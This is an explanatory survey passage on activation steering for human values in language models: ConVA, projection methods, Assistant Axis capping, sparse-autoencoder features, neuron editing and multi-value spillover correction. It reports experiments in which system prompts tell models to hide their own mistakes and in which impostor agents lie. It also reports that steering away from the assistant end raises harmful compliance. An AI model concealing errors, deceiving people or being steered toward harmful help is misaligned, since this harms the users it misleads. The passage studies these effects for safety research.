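Here **w** is the list of weights, |**w**| is its length and b is the bias. The logarithm converts the required probability into a required score. For a threshold of 0.9, that score is ln 9, or about 2.20. The activation (0.2, −0.1) has a score of −0.8, so the score has to rise by 3.00. Each unit of movement along (0.6, 0.8) raises it by 5, so the push is 3.00 / 5 = 0.60. The activation becomes (0.56, 0.38), and the probe now gives it a probability of 0.90. No smaller push would be enough, because movement at a right angle to the vector doesn't change the score. If the probability is already 0.9 or more, ConVA doesn't change the activation.

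Im and Li found that vectors from classifiers steered less well than differences in means, partly because the classifier vectors can be too short. ConVA avoids that problem by calculating the length of each push. The two kinds of vector's difference in direction may matter less than their difference in length. When Herbster and colleagues compared them for honesty and compassion in two models, the average cosine similarity was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of the four cases and 0.80 in the other.

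ConVA repeats the calculation at each layer where the probe is more than 90% accurate on test texts, except the last five layers, because steering those made the text less fluent. Jin and colleagues assume the final layers mainly arrange the wording and no longer process the value.

A separate classifier, called a gate, scores how closely the question relates to human values, and this score determines whether the model is steered at all. The question about the start-up should pass the gate, but the model should answer a question about the mass of Jupiter without steering.

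### How well ConVA worked

Jin and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-2-7b-chat. Three people judged whether its answers put the target value first. They said yes for 79%, 87% and 83% of the answers steered with ConVA, compared with 30%, 40% and 43% when a prompt asked the model to play someone who held the value. For contrastive activation addition, they said yes for 47% to 52%. About 86% of its answers were fluent, compared with at least 99% for ConVA.

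The comparison prompt was weak. For hedonism, it consisted of the statement "You have a high level of hedonism", a one-line definition and the question. It didn't tell the model to base its advice on hedonism, or even to mention it. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and newer models follow instructions much better. The researchers repeated the test on several later models, including Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion weights, and ConVA still had the highest success rate for most values. GPT-4o judged those comparisons, and the models are from 2024 or earlier.

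ConVA needs its gate because steering without it sharply lowers the model's score on knowledge questions. On four subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam (jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics), the unsteered model scored 0.476. With ConVA but no gate, the score fell to 0.272, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. With the gate, it was 0.455.

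The gate protects accuracy only on questions where it blocks steering. A question about a job offer is still steered, and a good answer may depend on facts about pensions or notice periods. The low score without the gate suggests that steering could make the model get those facts wrong too. Jin and colleagues did not check this, since they told GPT-4o to consider only grammar in their fluency test.

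They also tested ConVA with prompts that asked the model to play someone who violated the target value, and the success rate was no lower than without them. The formula helps explain this, because the push grows as the probe's score falls. If such a prompt lowered the example's score from −0.8 to −3, the push would increase from 0.60 to 1.04, and the probability would still end up at 0.9. A prompt can overcome the steering only by changing the answer in a way the probe doesn't detect.

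### Steering only the tokens below a boundary

Herbster and colleagues compared a fixed push with two methods that, like ConVA, first check each token. Both use the activation's reading along the vector, which is 0.04 for (0.2, −0.1). In the example, the probe's boundary is at a reading of 0.2, where the probability is 0.5. Tokens at or above the boundary stay as they are. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves every token below it to the same target, set in relation to the readings of well-behaved answers. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection reflects the token across the boundary:

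push = 2α × (boundary − reading)

This table shows how each method would change four readings, with a fixed push of 0.5, a target of 0.6 and a mirror strength of 1.

| Reading before | Fixed push | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mirror method makes large corrections only to tokens far below the boundary, while the fixed push also moves tokens that were fine.

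For the experiments, the researchers gave the models harmful system prompts. One kind told the model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in someone's code. Another made it dismissive toward people in distress. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with its MMLU accuracy under the same steering:

| Method | Honesty | MMLU, honesty vector | Compassion | MMLU, compassion vector |
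|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed push | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Checking each token first did not always preserve the model's knowledge. With the honesty vector, the target method lowered the MMLU score by about 16 percentage points, more than the fixed push did. On this model, ordinary text tends to fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the method pushed many harmless tokens all the way to the target. The mirror method lowered the score by only about three points, but it also restored less honesty. None of the methods matched the unsteered model with a good system prompt, which scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

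Much of the effect came from steering the prompt. When the researchers steered only the tokens the model generated, the honesty score with the fixed push fell from 75 to 38. They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the harmful instruction before the answer begins.

In ten-turn conversations, the fixed push also made the model repeat itself more. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with the compassion vector, but stayed stable with the mirror method.

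The honesty vector also worked in a setting unlike its training examples. In a version of the game Among Us, where two impostors lie to the rest of the crew, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The researchers attribute these gains to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduced ability. Their MMLU result contradicts that for the target method, so its impostors may just have played worse. The mirror method's result is therefore better evidence that honesty caused the gain.

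### Capping drift along the Assistant Axis

Steering can also keep a model close to its usual behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* found that models drift from their trained assistant character in emotional conversations, and tested a way to limit the drift. The researchers had three open models answer the same 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a jester, a consultant and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. The axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus the average for the characters it fully played.

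Constantly pushing a model toward the assistant end could reduce its abilities, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the work. The researchers therefore used activation capping, which acts only when the reading along the axis falls below a limit τ:

new activation = **h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

Despite its name, this cap sets a floor on the reading. Suppose the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 0.3. The activation (0.2, −0.1) has a reading of 0.04, so the minimum is 0.04 − 0.3 = −0.26, and the formula adds 0.26 times the axis, which raises the reading to 0.3. With a reading of 0.5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. ConVA's correction is the same operation with a different vector and floor. In the earlier example, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a reading of 0.64, so setting the floor at 0.64 gives the same push of 0.60.

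The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of readings across all the answers they had collected, in and out of character, which was close to the average reading for the normal assistant. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

They tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%) without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful answers to about 26% to 36% of them.

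The researchers also replayed individual conversations with the cap on. In one, a simulated user became convinced they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned their family was worried. The uncapped Qwen model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped one hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. These cases illustrate the effect but can't show how often it occurs. None of the models was a frontier model or used a separate reasoning step.

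A cap set in English may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal state was below the English floor. The cap would therefore alter even ordinary answers, especially in languages with little text on the web. The researchers did not measure how this would affect the quality of the answers.

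Capping the Assistant Axis, which isn't a Schwartz value, preserves the character that training produced, including any tendency toward cautious advice. A developer could instead set a similar minimum for security, so that the model's career advice never gave it too little weight but could otherwise vary.

### Pushing in the other direction

A negative strength subtracts the vector and usually reverses its effect. When a user proposed eating only dessert for every meal, Llama 2 called it a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added and explained why it was unhealthy when the vector was subtracted. Im and Li confirmed that subtraction works for all seven behaviours they studied, and again the difference in means worked best.

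Anyone who can steer a model toward safer behaviour can also steer it away. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests in nine languages with a prompt telling the model to play an unscrupulous character. The model gave useful help with 51% of the requests without steering, 23% when they steered it toward the assistant end of the axis and 58% when they steered it the other way. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people could use methods like theirs to produce biased or illegal content, though they expect no significant harm in the short term. For open models, the only safeguard they offer is asking users to behave ethically.

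The effect of subtracting a Schwartz value depends on the texts used for contrast, and it is not necessarily the opposite value on the circle. The Assistant Axis, for example, contrasts the assistant with a mixture of hundreds of characters. When steered far away from the assistant, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen often invented a human past, in one case a birth in São Paulo. The negative examples for ConVA's security vector describe people who choose freedom and unpredictability, so subtracting it might lead the model to recommend the start-up. If they had described people who forget to lock their doors, subtraction might only make the advice careless.

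## Can single features or neurons serve as controls for values?

A value vector for security captures every difference between the two sets of texts used to build it. These differences may include care with money, respect for rules and a habit of listing risks. A developer may want to strengthen only one of them, so researchers have looked for narrower controls in the features of sparse autoencoders and in the model's neurons.

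### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations from one layer of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation **h** into a long list of feature activities, almost all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the two steps in this form:

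- activities: **a** = σ(E**h** + **b**)
- rebuilt activation: **ĥ** = D**a** + **c**

E and D are tables of weights, **b** and **c** are constants, and σ sets negative results to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 features for small models to millions for Claude 3 Sonnet.

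Training has to balance an accurate copy against a short list of active features. A common loss is

loss = |**h** − **ĥ**|² + λ × (sum of the activities)

Suppose the activation is (−0.5, 0.5) and the dictionary has three features. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction and subtracts 0.1.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | (1, 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
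| Security | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Family | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.2 | 0 |

With **c** at zero, the decoder returns 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, 0.48), which misses the original by (−0.14, 0.02). With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.02 for the error plus 0.12 for the activity, or 0.14. Setting "security" to 0.73 and "family" to 0.10 would rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty alone would be 0.17. Training therefore leaves "family" off, which results in a small error. With λ = 0.05, the exact version would have the lower loss. *LangFIR* (2026) describes other designs, which keep only the largest few activities or set everything below a learned threshold to zero.

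An autoencoder's features have no labels after training. Usually a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description as its label. A second model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on example texts, and the label's score depends on how good the predictions are, as in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026).

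To steer, the software can fix one feature's activity at a chosen level, say 1.6 for security. Decoding the new list gives (−0.96, 1.28), but this drops whatever the dictionary failed to represent. Adding the reconstruction error back solves that problem. If **ĥ**′ is the rebuilt activation after the change and **d** is the feature's direction, then

new activation = **ĥ**′ + (**h** − **ĥ**) = **h** + (new activity − old activity) × **d**

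The result is (−1.1, 1.3). The other features cancel out, so this is ordinary activation steering along one direction, with a strength that varies by token. A token where security is already at 1.6 stays the same. Many studies instead add a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) does.

### Anthropic's test on social bias

Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether this kind of control also works for social bias and politics, steering 29 related features at strengths from −20 to 20. The researchers measured knowledge with MMLU and a medical test, bias with a multiple-choice test covering nine categories, and political leaning with questions on abortion and immigration.

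Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 left the model's knowledge largely intact for all 29 features, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The effects on bias and opinion within the range were mixed.

| Feature | Strength | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple perspectives | 0 to 5 | Age bias down 17%, disability bias down 7% |
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Gender bias up 10%, age bias up 13% |
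| Anti-abortion stance | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers up 3.9% |

The study's most successful feature, "multiple perspectives", tended to lower bias in all nine categories without making the model less accurate on the bias test. A "neutrality" feature also lowered bias but may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

The feature for gender bias awareness did the opposite of what its name suggests. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example that helps explain why. When asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and added a comment on nursing as a mostly female profession. At 12, it discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead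 of the nurse. The feature evidently makes the model bring up gender, which a test of bias can count as more bias. Anthropic tentatively offers the same explanation.

The immigration result is harder to explain. The weaker feature's label covers texts about foreigners taking jobs from native workers, including texts that reject the idea. Anthropic suggests that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. Prompts had a similar side effect. The model chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time when told to be generally against abortion, compared with 16% when told to be generally supportive of abortion rights. The two topics may therefore be linked in what the model has learned about people's opinions. If so, a more precise feature would not remove the link.

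The study covers 29 of the millions of features in one model from 2024. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so small differences may be noise.

### When a feature is active and what it does

Anthropic concluded that knowing which texts activate a feature isn't enough to predict what turning it up will do. In the equations, the encoder's weights determine when the feature is active, while the decoder's direction determines what steering adds. Training connects the two only through reconstructing one layer's activations, and the loss doesn't depend on what the model goes on to write.

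Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2 models. They first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction favours most. A feature has a high input score if the tokens that activate it are also on this list. For the output score, they boosted the feature strongly on the neutral text "In my experience," and took the best-ranked token from the list. The score is the increase in

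(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

One feature was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

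Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly detect input, and those in the last third mostly promote output. About 60% of features had an output score below 0.01. Discarding them raised the average number of target tokens in a short continuation from about 0.5 or 0.6 to around 1, and improved results two- to threefold on a benchmark of steering methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) relabelled features using labelled datasets, but still found steering with them weaker than prompting.

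The output score suits concepts with their own vocabulary, such as hair, but vocabulary is a poor guide to the values in an answer. Features in the middle layers also scored low on both measures, yet steering toward values tends to work best in those layers. A developer looking for a security feature would probably do better to amplify each candidate on a few hundred advice questions and have a judge score the advice.

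Testing whether a feature can serve as a control requires more than one steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active where the model says it is not a person. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Turning the feature up to a strength of 1,000 reduced this to 0%. At 500, about a third of the average length of an activation at that layer, the model spoke as a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, but only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Turning down a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, in which the model spoke as a collective "we".

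The researchers also suppressed three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three replaced content in some of those texts with placeholders. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers distorted the activations by the same amount in random directions. The three features together therefore support something that none of their labels mentions. A developer who turns down one feature for caution might see no effect because others take over, while turning down several might damage unrelated answers.

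One concept can also be split across several similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features whose directions closely resembled a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so it recommends including these neighbours. It also found that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best strategy.

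### Editing the model's own neurons

An MLP neuron works much like a feature. Its incoming weights determine how active it is at each token, and it adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by that activity, to the residual stream. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weakened the case for autoencoders by showing that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

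Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, applied the idea to Schwartz's ten values, following a 2025 method from *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) that amplifies some neurons and silences others. Their method, NeVA, starts with the matched pairs of texts that Jin and colleagues wrote for ConVA. A probe trained on these pairs gives a direction for the value at each layer, and NeVA keeps only layers where the probe is more than 95% accurate. It then computes the cosine similarity, *s*, between the probe's direction and each neuron's output vector. Neurons with a high positive *s* support the value, and those with a strongly negative *s* oppose it. NeVA usually selects the 3% with the largest values in either direction and changes their activity *m* as the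 model writes:

new activity = *m* × (1 + sign(*m*) × sign(*s*) × β)

With β = 0.9, the usual setting, the edits for security look like this:

| Neuron's output vector | Activity before | Activity after |
|---|---|---|
| Supports security | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Supports security | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Opposes security | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Opposes security | −0.5 | −0.95 |

Negative activity reverses a neuron's output vector, which is why NeVA strengthens the neuron in the last row. A neuron at zero stays at zero, so NeVA can only amplify or weaken what the question has already activated, whereas adding a vector can introduce something new.

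The researchers edited about 6,900 neurons for one value, so these are not single-neuron controls. That number is 3% of the MLP neurons in layers 11 to 26 of Llama 3 8B, which has 14,336 per layer. Editing the same number of random neurons left the answers close to those of the unedited model.

On Llama 3 8B, NeVA had a higher success rate than ConVA, contrastive activation addition and fine-tuning for all ten values, and at least 97% of its answers were fluent. For achievement, the success rate was 6% without steering, 28% with ConVA and 52% with NeVA. Selecting 5% of the neurons raised NeVA's rate to 64% but lowered fluency to 93%. With NeVA, the average MMLU score fell from 65.7% to 64.1%. ConVA also scored 64.1%, even though the researchers had removed its gate. Jin and colleagues reported a much larger loss for ConVA without a gate on Llama 2.

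The success rate favors one-sided advice because the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was instructed to mark an answer as a failure if it showed any sign of weighing pros and cons. One question was whether someone should choose a celebrity chef's cooking class over a community workshop. ConVA's answer considered both options, while NeVA's recommended the class because people deserve a treat. A judge looking for hedonism would prefer NeVA's answer, but a user might not. The printed instructions for achievement also mention "a strong preference for security", apparently left over from another value's prompt.

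Yang and colleagues' main claim is that NeVA affects other values less. They call the unwanted increases leakage and measure them as

leakage ratio = rise in another value / rise in that value when it is the target

The average ratio was 0.402 for NeVA and 0.673 for ConVA. NeVA's leakage also stayed mostly within the same higher-order group, so steering toward security would mainly raise conformity and tradition. But the ratio divides each side effect by how much the method can raise that value when targeting it, which favours the stronger method. ConVA can raise achievement by 22 points when targeting it, and NeVA can raise it by 46. If steering toward power raised achievement by 11 points under both methods, ConVA's ratio would be 0.5 and NeVA's would be 0.24. Some of the improvement must reflect NeVA's larger effect on its targets, but we can't tell how much from the averages alone. The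 ratio also leaves out values that fall. The tests used single questions and one value at a time, and Yang and colleagues warn that combining edits for several values could be unstable.

### Goodfire's claim about neurons

NeVA selects neurons by their direction, regardless of what each one detects. If people could interpret individual neurons, they could choose them by meaning. In an essay published on October 15, 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that they mostly can. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative directions in which it can be active. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay reports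 similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for polysemanticity. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which Cammarata says detects a V shape. Other neurons seem to have generalized. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

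Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The model is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard for "one meaning" or both.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. He said the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to a harmful plan when it is active alongside others. Mowshowitz considers the work important but says the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare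 like with like. Cammarata himself calls the audit preliminary.

### What readable neurons would mean for values

If the claim holds, a developer could skip the autoencoder and look up what each neuron responds to. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how developers might turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception. But Cammarata expects "deception" to break up into smaller parts, and values probably would too. One neuron in the essay tracks the feeling of being proved right when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata says neurons like this, for feelings and social cues, are among the most common kinds found.

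A model may therefore have many neurons for things like relief at having paid the rent or unease about an unsigned contract, but none for security as a whole. Adjusting these neurons could give a developer finer control than any value vector, for example by strengthening concern for a user's savings without also making the model suspicious of strangers.

The lesson from Anthropic's study would still apply, because we can know when a neuron is active without knowing what turning it up would do. The *Neuron Persona Library* turned each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked, "Who are you?" The model said it was someone or something other than an AI in only about 4% of the replies.

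Groups of neurons have clearer effects. In the Goodfire essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changes the answer to "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes similar experiments on smaller models, which tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group.

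Changing a whole group of neurons flipped the model's preference in 28 of 32 riddles. In each of those 28, one to eight neurons from the group were enough, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the preference alone. A group found on one riddle also worked on rewordings of it, but had much less effect on other riddles. Neurons that change the advice about the start-up might have little effect on advice about buying a house, and turning them down might leave other neurons that produce the same cautious advice.

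Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how setting neurons to zero can mislead. Zeroing 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the activity they had on questions about other capitals changed nothing. They were almost equally active on every question, so they carried no detectable information about which city was correct. Anyone who finds what seem to be security neurons should run the same check, giving them the activity they have on a question where security is not at stake. If the career advice stays as cautious as before, the model probably needs those neurons to answer at all, and they are not a control for security.

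## What else changes when a value is steered, and can several be balanced?

Steering career advice toward security can also change how much weight the advice gives to what the person's parents or boss would think. This effect on other values is called spillover, and part of it is determined by the geometry of the value vectors before the model generates any text.

### Why one push moves two values

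Suppose the vectors for security and conformity each have a length of 1, and their cosine is 0.7. In two dimensions, security could be (1, 0) and conformity (0.7, 0.71). Adding the security vector to an activation raises its security reading by 1, but also raises its conformity reading by 0.7. Changing the steering strength doesn't separate the two, because both increases scale with it.

Subtracting some of the conformity vector at the same time does help. If a is the amount of the security vector and b the amount of the conformity vector, the developer needs

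- change in security: a + 0.7b = 1
- change in conformity: 0.7a + b = 0

The second equation gives b = −0.7a, which turns the first into 0.51a = 1. The solution is a = 1.96 and b = −1.37, so the combined push is (1, −0.98). This push is about 1.4 times as long as the original, which is a drawback because strong steering degrades the text.

| What the software adds | Change in security | Change in conformity | Length of push |
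|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × security | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1.96 × security − 1.37 × conformity | 1 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 1.27 × security − 0.39 × conformity | 1 | 0.5 | 1.04 |

In the last row, the developer wants conformity to rise half as much as security. The software still has to subtract a little of the conformity vector, because the security vector alone raises conformity too much.

With more values, the same equations use a Gram matrix, G, which lists the product of every vector with every other. For vectors of length 1, these products are the cosines. If **w** lists the changes the developer wants, then

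coefficients = G⁻¹**w**

The readings then change by G × G⁻¹**w** = **w**, exactly as requested. The correction requires a much longer push when the vectors are nearly parallel. At a cosine of 0.9, the amounts in the two-value example would be 5.26 and −4.74, and the push would be 2.3 times as long.

### A test on climate questions

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) tested this correction on 1,255 climate questions from StackExchange. They grouped 12 candidate values into four: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to the future. Each value's vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that tell it to play a champion of that value and its mean activations on neutral prompts.

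In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the four vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.87. More than 70% of their variation lay along one shared direction, which the researchers interpret as a general tendency to be opinionated. This direction may be related to the push to comply that Han and colleagues found in prompted vectors, since the four vectors also come from prompts.

To measure the results, a judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered answer to the same question and decided which one emphasized a given value more. A tie counted as half a win. The target effect is the steered answers' win rate on the value they were steered toward, and spillover is their average win rate on the other three. A rate of 50% therefore means no change. The study's main score is

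net steering effect = target effect − spillover

These are the averages over 200 test questions:

| Steering | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |

One question was how to get a landlord to install better insulation. With steering toward accuracy but no correction, the answer was a case based on cost savings and property value. With the correction, the advice to the tenant was to check the attic, take photographs and measure how well the walls hold heat.

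The rise from 5.9% to 14.0% is statistically reliable but modest. The corrected answers won on the target value only 6.8 percentage points more often than chance, and 1.6 points more often than the uncorrected ones. Most of the gain comes from the fall in spillover, which is hard to interpret as removing an unwanted side effect because the other values had barely moved on average under uncorrected steering (49.4%). The correction pushed them below their level in the unsteered answers. The score counts this as an improvement, but someone who wants more attention to security may not want less attention to everything else.

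People who checked 240 of the comparisons saw a different pattern. On the target value, they chose the steered answer 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. On the other values, the figures were 14% and 12%. Their choices confirm that the correction helps, but mainly on the target value. These rates include ties and leave out how often people preferred the unsteered answer, so they can't show whether the other values fell.

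Part of the gain may also come from steering harder. For social justice, the published cosines imply adding about 4.7 times its own vector and subtracting about 3.1 times the vector for duties to the future, along with smaller amounts of the other two. Unless the software rescaled the result, the combined vector was about twice as long as the uncorrected one. Pan and colleagues say that more strength does not make uncorrected steering more selective, but in their trial with 20 questions per setting, its net effect rose from 4.4% at a strength of 26 to 11.7% at 45. Corrected steering scored 10.4% at 26 and did better at every matched setting, but a fairer comparison would match the lengths of the vectors added.

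The correction also helped on other models, though the effects were smaller. On Llama 3.1 8B, no corrected method scored above 6%, and on Qwen2.5-7B the net effect rose from 2.5% to 7.2%. In a separate test on medical ethics with the 3B model, the net effect rose from 2.5% to 14.2%.

### Detecting a value and steering toward it

The study also trained probes for the four values. In Llama 3.1 8B, each probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the matching steering vector, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value differ from those that steer it.

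Herbster and colleagues found nearly the opposite for honesty and compassion, with cosines above 0.9 in most cases. The training data probably explains much of the difference. The climate probes learned to detect whether a question involves a value, while the steering vectors came from changing the role the model was playing. A question about floods in poor neighbourhoods involves social justice even if the answer discusses only drainage. A probe trained on answers that do or do not favour social justice might have been much closer to the steering vector.

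On the 3B model, steering with the probe directions had a net effect of 5.8% without any correction, about the same as with the uncorrected steering vectors, although the paper calls the probe directions "causally inert". On the 8B model, the probe directions had an effect close to zero.

### Asking for a mixture

The formula gives exact coefficients even for a request such as "security should count twice as much as self-direction". If the vectors for these nearly opposite values had a cosine of −0.5, each would partly cancel the other. Raising the security reading by 1 and the self-direction reading by 0.5 would then require adding 1.67 times the security vector and 1.33 times the self-direction vector. But the advice might not change in the same proportion.

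Pan and colleagues tested five mixtures that gave equal weight to two or three of the four climate values, using 100 questions for each mixture. The average net effect was −2.6% without the correction and 1.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A prompt that named the values to emphasize and those to leave alone did better, at 6.2%. This is some of the first direct evidence on mixtures, and it doesn't support the idea that prompts handle them worse than steering does. Unequal weights, the main attraction of a numerical control, remain untested.

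The correction did worst when the values in the mixture were most alike. The vectors for social justice and duties to the future had a cosine similarity of 0.87. When the researchers asked for both values, uncorrected steering had a net effect of 15.5% and corrected steering only 3.5%. The correction separates similar vectors, but this request was to steer toward both values at once. For such cases, the researchers propose a weaker correction, (G + βI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and a larger β tolerates more overlap. They worked out its geometry but did not test it on answers.

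The correction helped more when there were many values to keep apart. When one of eight or ten climate values was requested at a time, uncorrected steering had a net effect of about −3.5%, meaning that the other values rose more than the requested one. With the correction, the net effect was 9.0% for eight values and 6.7% for ten.

### Building vectors that overlap less

Choosing better examples can also reduce overlap. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 organizational values, such as confidentiality, innovation and respect, and lists the values involved in each of its workplace scenarios. The researchers first compared answers that followed all the listed values with answers that violated them all. The resulting vectors were almost the same for every value, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94, because each mainly captured the difference between complying and not complying.

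Their method, Value-Isolating Activation Steering (VIAS), changes one value at a time. One prompt lists all the scenario's values, and a second leaves out only the target. The researchers keep the two answers if a judge finds that the first follows the target value, the second doesn't, and both still follow at least half of the others. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, only 384 to 803 passed this check. The overlap fell sharply, to an average absolute cosine of about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

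The table shows how often answers followed every value listed for a scenario. For steering, the researchers combined all the vectors into one and used it on every scenario.

| Model | No intervention | Prompt | VIAS | Prompt and VIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 67.4% | 62.4% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 72.6% |

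Prompting and steering together did best on all three models, but the gain over prompting alone could be due to chance on Qwen and Mistral. On Phi, the gain was large but depended on the layer. The combined vector may work mostly as a general encouragement to comply. Using only the vectors for the values in the current scenario produced no better compliance than using the combined vector.

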